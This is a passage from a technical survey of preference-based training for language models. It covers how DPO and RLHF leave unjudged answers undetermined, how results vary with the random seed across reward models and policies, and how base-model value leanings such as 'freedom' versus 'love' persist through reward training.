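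*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) places ordinary RLHF between these cases. DPO compares the policy with the reference policy only on answers in the dataset. RLHF samples answers from the policy during training, so the penalty for diverging from the reference policy also applies to answers that nobody judged. If learned rewards stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's divergence is at most 2R′/β. The paper then bounds the policy's shortfall on the penalised objective by a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared reward error on the reference policy's answers. C is the largest factor by which any policy within that divergence can raise an answer's probability above the reference policy's. For DPO, C has to be the largest such factor for any policy at all, whatever its divergence.

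The bound for RLHF can still be very loose. A policy with a divergence of 5 can give half its probability to an answer that is more than 20,000 times less likely under the reference policy. In the summarisation experiments of Song and colleagues, policies trained with DPO reached average divergences of 45 and 69, depending on model size.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO can lose an unlimited amount on the penalised objective, but this is less serious than it sounds because a small shift in probability can cause it. In their example, the reference policy never gives the third of three answers, so putting any probability on that answer makes the penalty infinite. With reward errors of 0.01 and β = 1, the policy in the proof puts only about 1% of its probability on it.

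Collecting new comparisons on the trained policy's own answers helps more directly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that any method limited to comparisons of the base policy's answers needs a number of them at least proportional to a coverage measure divided by the square of the target error. With large enough batches of fresh comparisons, each DPO update improves the coverage for the next, and the overhead is exponentially smaller.

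### DPO policies that favour unjudged answers

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe all the policies that reach the minimum of the DPO loss in a simple setting. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. Each pair then contributes −log σ(Δ) to the loss, where

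Δ = β · log[π(winner) · π_ref(loser) / (π(loser) · π_ref(winner))]

This term keeps falling towards zero as Δ grows, and changing Δ for one pair doesn't constrain the others. The ratio inside the logarithm must therefore go to infinity for every pair, for any β > 0 (Proposition 1). If the reference policy gives every answer a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the probability of every losing answer must fall to zero, while the probability of each winning answer only needs to stay above zero. Any policy that meets these two conditions is optimal, even one that gives nearly all its probability to answers nobody judged (Corollary 1).

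Two policies can fit the same feedback equally well and still favor different answers. For example, there may be three possible answers, A, B and C, where the only feedback is one comparison in which A beat B, and the reference policy gives all three the same probability. The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is then log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the trained policy's probabilities of A and B, and β is a positive constant. One policy can give A about 99% and C about 1%, while another does the reverse. Their losses are equal if b/a is the same in both, because the loss depends only on that ratio.

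| Probability of B | Mostly A, β = 1 | Mostly C, β = 1 | Mostly A, β = 0.1 | Mostly C, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁷ | below 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.010 | 0.016 |

Both losses approach zero as the probability of B approaches zero. For the same probability of B, the policy that mostly answers A fits slightly better, but the other policy matches it exactly if it makes B 99 times rarer. A smaller β only means B has to become much rarer before the loss gets close to its minimum.

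The example combines two separate problems. B's probability falls to zero because the only recorded vote went against it. With a 73% split, as in the earlier example, the best ratio of A's probability to B's would be finite, but the feedback still wouldn't determine C's probability. This second problem doesn't depend on the assumption that no answer appears in two pairs.

The assumption of a separate parameter for each answer matters more. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is more realistic than it looks, because datasets often have one judgement per pair and models have billions of parameters. But a language model uses the same weights for all its answers. Song and colleagues give an example in which the features of B lie exactly halfway between those of A and C. If the reward is linear in those features and A is worth one unit more than B, then B must be worth one unit more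 than C, whereas with separate parameters the comparison of A and B would leave C's reward undetermined.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that DPO allows more policies than RLHF does. Every policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for any such reward model. In their counterexample, the reference policy never gives response C, so RLHF cannot give it either, while DPO allows a policy that puts 10% probability on response A and 90% on C. The difference depends on the reference policy giving C zero probability. Language models give every text some probability, so for them any policy that DPO allows is also optimal for some reward model that fits equally well, provided rewards can be arbitrarily large.

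Limits on the reward restore the difference. Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.1% and splits the rest evenly between A and B. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the best fit gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. C's reward can't exceed A's, so the trained policy gives C no more than about 1/500 of A's probability, whatever the value of β. The DPO loss doesn't include such a limit.

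### When the policy cannot express the true preferences

Shared parameters limit how much the probabilities of unjudged answers can vary, but they can also prevent DPO from fitting the feedback on judged answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study this problem in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assuming unlimited comparisons. An estimator is misspecified when the true model is not among those it can fit.

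DPO can choose only among the rewards β log(π/π_ref) that its policies imply. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it picks the reward r that minimises

Σ n_ij · KL(true choice probability for i and j ‖ choice probability under r)

where n_ij is the number of times people compared answers i and j. If some policy implies the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and it gives more weight to the pairs that people compared more often. Collecting more data in the same proportions leaves the result unchanged.

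In their example, answers 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the answers weights of e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ produces the order 1, 3, 2 and lowering it produces 2, 3, 1, so no value of θ gives the correct order, 2, 1, 3. The table applies their formula with β = 1.

| Comparisons used | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average true reward |
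|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| Almost all between 1 and 3 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.85 |
| Almost all between 1 and 2 | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 |
| Almost all between 2 and 3 | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.75 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 1.17 |

People prefer answer 1 to answer 3, so when that pair dominates the data, DPO raises θ. This lowers the probability of answer 2, the best one, and makes the policy worse than before training. The reference policy covers all three answers equally, so good coverage alone doesn't prevent the failure.

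A separate reward model that can represent all three rewards would learn them correctly from the same comparisons. The best policy for the penalised objective then has θ close to −1 and gives answer 2 about 66% of the time, regardless of the counts. This advantage depends on the reward model being flexible enough, and we can also only assume that a real network is.

The result differs from strict predictive multiplicity because each set of counts in the example leads to a single best policy. The arbitrary choice comes earlier, when the developer decides which pairs to show people. Two developers who show different pairs to the same population could collect unlimited judgements and still train policies that prefer different answers.

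Gopalan and colleagues assume the model has too few parameters to represent every possible reward, while Fisch and colleagues assume it has enough to fit every recorded pair. Both can be true of the same language model, which may have more parameters than comparisons but far fewer than possible answers. With a small dataset, the freedom that Fisch and colleagues describe seems the more likely problem. Misspecification becomes more important as the dataset grows and covers more answers.

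Gopalan and colleagues also tested a version of DPO with extra adjustable variables that compensate for the missing flexibility. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on data from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, reached 52.0% accuracy on that set with this version, compared with 46.6% with ordinary DPO. The gain fits their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that misspecification caused the whole difference.

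### Whether training reaches the bad policies

Training may never reach a policy that is optimal in the sense of Fisch and colleagues. In the example where A beat B, suppose the policy has one score per answer and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Gradient descent on the DPO loss then raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. If all three answers start with equal probabilities, C's probability falls steadily towards zero and A's approaches 100%. The policy that gives C 99% has practically the same loss, but training moves away from it.

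Training takes a different path if the reference policy gives A 1%, B 66% and C 33%. At first, B loses more probability than A gains, and the difference goes to C. C rises to about 67% before A overtakes it, so a developer who stops early could release a policy that gives an answer nobody judged twice its original probability.

In small simulations, DPO has also raised the probability of answers that the feedback did not cover. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, and in one case DPO raised the probability of an unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some unjudged answers, but the KL penalty kept the RLHF policy from favouring them. Song and colleagues simulated 500 unrelated answers and compared only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the data contained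 no information about their quality. When they used 100 answers that shared 16 features and compared 50 of them, both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best answer, even though it was not one of the 50.

Fisch and colleagues study a very simple language model that chooses each word independently of the others. They prove that when the winner and the loser differ in the counts of more than one word, gradient descent steadily lowers an upper limit on the winner's probability. Suppose the vocabulary is "yes", "no", "it" and "is", all equally likely at first, and "yes it is" beats "no it is". Training raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. The winner's probability rises from 1.6% to 2.2%, then falls to 0.2% by the time each score has moved by 3. At that point the model produces "yes yes yes" 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen only from 0.69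 to 0.44, so the winner's probability drops long before the loss nears its minimum. A real language model accounts for word order and can learn that "yes yes yes" is a poor answer, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

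## Experiments that repeat training with a new random seed

Researchers can test whether real training produces the conflicting models that the proofs allow by training the same model several times on the same feedback and changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting values of any new weights and the order of the data. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so differences between the finished models come from chance.

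*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating training with a new seed to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Across its repeated fine-tuning runs of a language model, results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. That error bar accounts for the limited number of test questions but not for differences between the trained models.

### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

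Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the founding experiment on reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same judgements with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. The third, checking whether a summary is consistent with its source, used individually labelled examples.

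The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of n outputs from a single policy, a method called best-of-n that developers sometimes use in place of reinforcement learning. It is also a good test of whether reward models agree, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt can't change which output scores highest. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same output.

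| Outputs to choose from | Summaries, different pretraining runs | Summaries, same pretraining run | Dialogue, different pretraining runs | Dialogue, same pretraining run | Agreement by pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 81% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 67% | 75% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% | 6% |
| 32 | 32% | 50% | 35% | 47% | 3% |

With 16 outputs, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on both tasks at all three sizes. Models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed still disagreed on 43% of the summaries.

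These percentages can exaggerate how much the disagreement matters, because a tiny difference in scores changes the winner when several of the 16 outputs are about equally good. The scores themselves are a better measure. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 units above an average summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored that choice 1.96 units above average, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 above, about three quarters of the original figure. Some drop is normal with any noisy score, because picking the highest one favours outputs that the scorer happens to overrate. The further drop from 1.96 to 1.68 suggests that models from one pretraining run share errors that models from other runs don't make.

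Agreement fell further when the researchers trained a policy with RLHF. Every 2,000 steps they sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less similar as training went on, especially when the penalty for leaving the reference policy was small, and pairs from different pretraining runs agreed least. Both results are expected if the reward models are underspecified. An earlier workshop version, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, also reports that the finished policies depended heavily on the reward model's pretraining seed.

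Only comparing models from the same pretraining run isolates the effect of chance in fine-tuning. The five pretraining runs also used different samples of web text, because none got through the whole corpus, so comparisons between runs include some variation in data. Retraining also can't reveal an error that all the runs share. For example, all the summarisation reward models that the researchers checked pushed policies towards much longer summaries, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

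### Ten scores for the same answer

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured how much the scores themselves differ. They fitted ten reward models, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B-it, to about 50,000 comparisons. All ten scored the preferred answers in four parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The variance across the ten scores for an answer ranged from about 3 to 14, and its median was above 3.8 in every part.

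A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 units. This is a wide spread, because under the Bradley–Terry model people should choose the higher-scoring of two answers 88% of the time when their scores differ by 2. To rule out harmless constants added to a model's scores, the researchers also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, and found that it was substantial too.

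The ten models were less independent than this suggests. The researchers trained one complete model, froze everything except its output layer, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten layers for half a pass through the data. Each layer has only 2,048 weights, and all ten use the same features, so the spread is surprisingly large. It fits the linear case described earlier, in which the comparisons leave some directions in the weights undetermined, so those directions can keep their random starting values. But half a pass may also have been too short to remove differences that the comparisons do constrain. The paper doesn't give separate accuracies for the ten layers, so some may fit the data worse than others and fall outside a strict candidate set.

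*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found much more stability when it retrained its reward model with five seeds. The overall score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, varied by only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was Ties, a part of the test that depends on subtle differences in preference. Its score varied by 0.072, a spread that is hidden in the overall score. Across five runs with the same seed, that variation fell to 0.008, so most of it came from the seed and little from the hardware.

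### Policies trained with different seeds

Policies can also have the same overall score but differ on some kinds of question. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical events, includes experiments that train the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B with two seeds for each preference-training method. The starting model, preference data and test questions were the same for both seeds. The two runs of SimPO, a relative of DPO, both scored 57.2% overall. The two runs of KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, scored 47.8% and 50.3%. Nearly all of that gap came from questions about four or five events, where the second run scored 6.5 points higher. On four-event questions, this meant 13 more correct answers out of 200. Both runs scored 14.5% on six-event questions. Two runs are too few to estimate how much scores typically vary between seeds, but they show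 that an average can hide some of the variation.

Two runs with equal accuracy on the same set of questions may get different ones right. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85.1% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. On a harder task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68.4% and two runs differed on 21% of the items.

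The BoolQ result is well below what the theory allows. Under the bound of Marx and colleagues, two models with 15% error can disagree on up to 30% of the questions, and they would disagree on about 25% if their errors were unrelated. The five runs therefore made mostly the same mistakes. These tasks have known correct answers rather than human preferences, so the figures don't carry over directly to RLHF. They still illustrate that retrained models can disagree much less than models in the candidate set do in the worst case.

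Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how far the seed moves a model's political opinions. They built eleven training sets from survey questions that most US Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, raising the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five sequences of training methods. Every sequence began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Some then added DPO, and some added GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Training every combination of dataset, base model and sequence with three seeds produced 495 models.

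The researchers scored each model by the share of its answers that matched the Democratic majority, counting only answers that matched either party's majority. The table gives the typical standard deviation of this score across seeds, in percentage points.

| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
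| SFT, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

The random seed affected scores far less than the training data did. With supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama's score went from 0% to 99% as the share of Democratic answers in the data rose. Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning reduced the spread across seeds on all three models. Adding GRPO instead increased it on two of them, possibly because GRPO trains on answers that the model samples, which adds another source of randomness. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so small differences in the table aren't reliable.

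This experiment probably understates the freedom that sparse feedback leaves. The training data contained paraphrases of all the test questions used in the seed comparison, but according to the proofs, most of the freedom is in questions that the feedback doesn't cover. The score also pools all the questions, so two models that both score 50% could take the Democratic side on different issues.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed. The bias scores varied moderately from seed to seed, but their averages over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned model.

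The seed can also affect how safe a model is after fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. In the most extreme case, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the same data, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this gap may come from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores. Fine-tuning made both models more harmful on both datasets, though the size of the increase varied. The training was supervised and used harmless examples, so the experiment measures how easily chance changes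 safety behaviour but doesn't test how fully human preferences determine it.

Banerjee and colleagues ran many more repeats of RLHF itself. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary method for each of seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards. Between 18% and 48% of the policies ended up no better than the reference policy by the researchers' measure of true reward. The differences between policies were small, however. In six of the seven pairings, rewards ran from 1 to 100 and the policies' average rewards had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The runs in those six pairings also differed in more than the seed, because the researchers deliberately drew each reward at random from a range supplied by another language model. In the pairing where 48% of policies failed to beat the reference, training had evidently achieved almost nothing on average, so chance determined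 which policies did better than it. The researchers' variance-aware training method, which aims to reduce this risk, is discussed later with the conservative rules.

### Learned rewards that fail to train a second policy

In many robotics and game experiments, the reward model and the policy are trained together. The policy acts, people compare clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, the policy trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. Even if the policy ends up behaving well, the final reward model may not describe good behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the final reward model and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

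McKinney and colleagues worked mainly with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed. In place of a human judge, a program with access to the true reward made 2,000 noisy comparisons between clips. They varied how much they trained the original policy between rounds of comparisons. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50. More training made the original policy better but the new policies worse, although the number of comparisons stayed the same. They suspect that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons rarely cover the clumsy movements that a new policy has to get past, and the reward model guides it poorly.

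The cause is easier to see in a simpler environment, a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms joined by a small doorway. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and some reward models wrongly gave high scores to squares in it. Across 20 seeds, some new policies did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. The researchers calculated each new policy directly from the frozen reward, so chance in the second round of training can't explain the failures. The failures disappeared when the researchers averaged five reward models.

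In each pair, the original policy trained on a changing series of rewards, while the new one trained only on the last. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate chance as cleanly as changing only the seed would. It is most relevant to developers who reuse a reward model to train a later policy, because the first policy's success doesn't show that the reward model will work for another. It isn't yet known whether large language models fail in the same way. Even in a smaller grid world, extra practice by the original policy didn't make the new policies noticeably worse.

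### Policies that behave identically until the task changes

Gross and colleagues show how policies that differ only internally can conflict when conditions change. They trained 100 small networks to imitate an optimal taxi driver in a simulated grid, changing only the seed. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel.

The researchers compared the policies using a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach and calculates exact probabilities. A few test drives could have missed a difference between two policies, because passengers appear at random places. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine more groups, all of which failed at least some of the time. The 82 policies still differed in which inputs influenced their decisions most. The second most influential input was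 the fuel level for some and the taxi's horizontal position for others.

The researchers then took five policies from this group and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Policy 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
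| Policy 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who chose one of the five policies at random would have a 42% chance of success at seven jobs, while a majority vote always succeeds. At eight jobs the vote never succeeds, even though policy 2 sometimes does. The researchers also considered every action that at least one of the five policies would take. There is a way of choosing among these actions that always completes all ten jobs, but finding it requires a planner that knows the environment, and a deployed ensemble wouldn't have one.

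The check on the original task was exact, which no benchmark for language models can match, but it couldn't show which policy would perform well with a seventh job. The experiment doesn't establish whether the differences in influential inputs could have predicted this. It also used demonstrations from a computed expert, so it illustrates underspecification in policies generally and provides little evidence about human feedback in particular.

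### When chance enters training

Most of these repeats start from one pretrained model and vary only the later training. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this misses part of the variation. A much larger experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), also suggests this. It studied 150 language models with 1 billion parameters each, which came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Each pretrained model then went through the same safety training (supervised fine-tuning and DPO) with two different seeds.

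The researchers gave each model about 3,200 harmful prompts, sampled 20 responses to each one, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the limited number of samples. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of strong and weak points.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
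| The same pretraining run, with a new seed for safety training | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with a new pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining data nor the run | 0.779 |

Repeating safety training with a new seed hardly changed which prompts a model refused. A new pretraining run changed this considerably, and changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference. The safety training seed had more effect on the overall refusal rate than on which prompts were refused. It accounted for 19% of the variation in that rate between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the pretraining data.

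For the second row, Chang and colleagues pretrained the models for one dataset again from the original seed. The starting weights and data order were the same, yet the new models resembled the originals only slightly more than models trained from a different seed did. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out arithmetic apparently grow over a long training run. Recording the seed is therefore not enough to recreate a pretrained model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by contrast, fixing the seed removed most of the variation among reward models on the unstable part of the test.

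All 150 models received the same kind of safety training, but the researchers didn't select them for equal fit to the preference data, so they aren't strictly a candidate set. Pretraining doesn't always matter more than fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model, in which a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than a new fine-tuning seed.

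These experiments don't show how large the effect is in frontier models, which developers rarely train twice. The largest models in experiments that repeated pretraining had 3 billion parameters, and the largest in those that repeated only later training had 9 billion. Within that range, larger models didn't clearly agree more. In the summarisation experiment of Eisenstein and colleagues, two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same best of 16 outputs 70% of the time at 220 million parameters, 65% at 770 million and 57% at 3 billion. For models from different runs, the figures were 45%, 39% and 40%. In the refusal experiment, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1 billion. Neither experiment covers a wide enough range of sizes to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger, whose developers also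 use more feedback and collect it from newer policies.

The main obstacle is computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, using about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip per run. A single chip would need about 17 years for all ten. Repeating only the preference training would take much less computing time and could be practical even for a frontier model. But if refusals in a frontier model behave as they do in the small models, this would miss most of the variation in which prompts the model refuses.

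## Experiments on which candidate training favours

Retraining with new seeds can't reveal a tendency that every run shares. Even when several policies fit the feedback equally well, someone who knows the training procedure may be able to predict which one training will produce. Researchers look for such tendencies by changing the base model while keeping the feedback fixed, or by adding a second possible explanation of the feedback to the data and checking which one the model learns.

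### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined reward models without choosing the test answers in advance. They scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 of them and Meta's Llama models about 128,000, few enough to rank them all.

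The researchers used ten leading public reward models to rank the tokens. One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model scored forms of "love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored forms of "freedom" highest.

In the Llama-based ranking, "freedom" came first with a score of 3.36 and "LOVE" second with 3.25, a gap so small that under the Bradley–Terry model people should choose "freedom" only 53% of the time. In lower case, "love" scored 2.28, so capitalisation changed the score more than the choice between the two words did. But training a policy can magnify small gaps. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.11 triples the odds of "freedom" against "LOVE" compared with the reference policy.

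Across the ten models, base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly the models ranked tokens. Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how close together two models stood on the RewardBench leaderboard. Base model is hard to separate from leaderboard rank and model size in this sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th and had 27 billion parameters, while all six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th and had at most 8 billion.

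*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers attachment to other people, with words such as "family" and "friendship".

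On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the question about the worst thing. This suggests that the scores depend on what the words mean, since a general tilt towards certain words would have produced the same order for both questions. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

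A second word list showed differences on other moral concepts. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and purity lower. But for authority, loyalty and purity, the pattern was the same whether the question asked about the best or the worst thing, so part of those differences may have little to do with values.

### The same leaning before reward training

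If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to agency and communion words, and found the same split. It appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers usually turn into reward models, and in the pretrained versions, before any of that later training.

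They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward, using the log ratio of their probabilities as DPO does. This ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. A word with p = 10% and q = 40% scores 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log ratio five times as large but scores only about three billionths. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered those words.

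Out of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers then compared every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 model pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size. A difference that recurs across model sizes and versions is unlikely to be an accident of one pretraining run.

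### The same comparisons on two base models

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained them on the same comparisons with the same settings. One dataset contained about 77,000 comparisons. They also drew samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset.

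During training on the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over about the first 4,000 of some 9,600 steps and then stayed roughly constant. Gemma's scores for agency words such as "choice" rose, as did Llama's for communion words such as "families", but the gap never closed. The number of comparisons affected the final gap, although their source made little difference, and the gap faded only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

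That figure does not apply to every model. The researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and the other two did not close even with 106,000 comparisons, and it did not narrow at all during training on the 77,000 comparisons.

Two published reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a term to the objective to preserve each base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. The "Love" and "Freedom" models belong to the same series, so that example may overstate the gap that ordinary training would produce.

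The gap probably lasts because comparisons constrain only the differences that appear in the data, as in the linear case described earlier. People comparing chatbot answers rarely choose between freedom and love, so their choices do little to change the relative scores of those words. In the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, although a word's frequency should have no bearing on whether it is a good answer. The researchers suspect that word probabilities from the base model carry over into the reward, which may also be how the leaning gets in, but nobody has traced the mechanism.

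On this account, feedback that does address a question should be able to override the base model, as it did in the political experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

Christian and colleagues distinguish their result from ordinary predictive multiplicity. They argue that a new seed changes a model in idiosyncratic ways, while the base model's family has a systematic effect that persists across sizes, versions and datasets. An ensemble of Llama-based reward models with different seeds could therefore agree on "Freedom", which would wrongly suggest that the feedback had determined that choice.

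Scoring every token works only for questions with very short answers, and comparisons between model families have to leave out tokens that only one family uses. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but such answers are still very different from normal chatbot replies. The controlled runs used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much the gap varies by chance. The ten public models ranked between 3rd and 40th on RewardBench in September 2025, so they are only a loose candidate set.

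### Base models and the behaviour of finished policies

Reward scores matter only if they affect what a policy does. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured policies directly, using a task that psychologists had designed to study politeness. For example, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The policy is told the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies. From many of these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a policy puts on being informative, on being kind and on appearing to care about both.

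Researchers trained policies for every combination of two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both instruction-tuned), two feedback datasets and two training methods (DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF). Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did under both datasets and both methods. As one would expect, UltraFeedback, which rewards truthful answers and following instructions, raised the weight on information, and a dataset that emphasises harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. But the datasets shifted each base model from its own starting point without making the two converge. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

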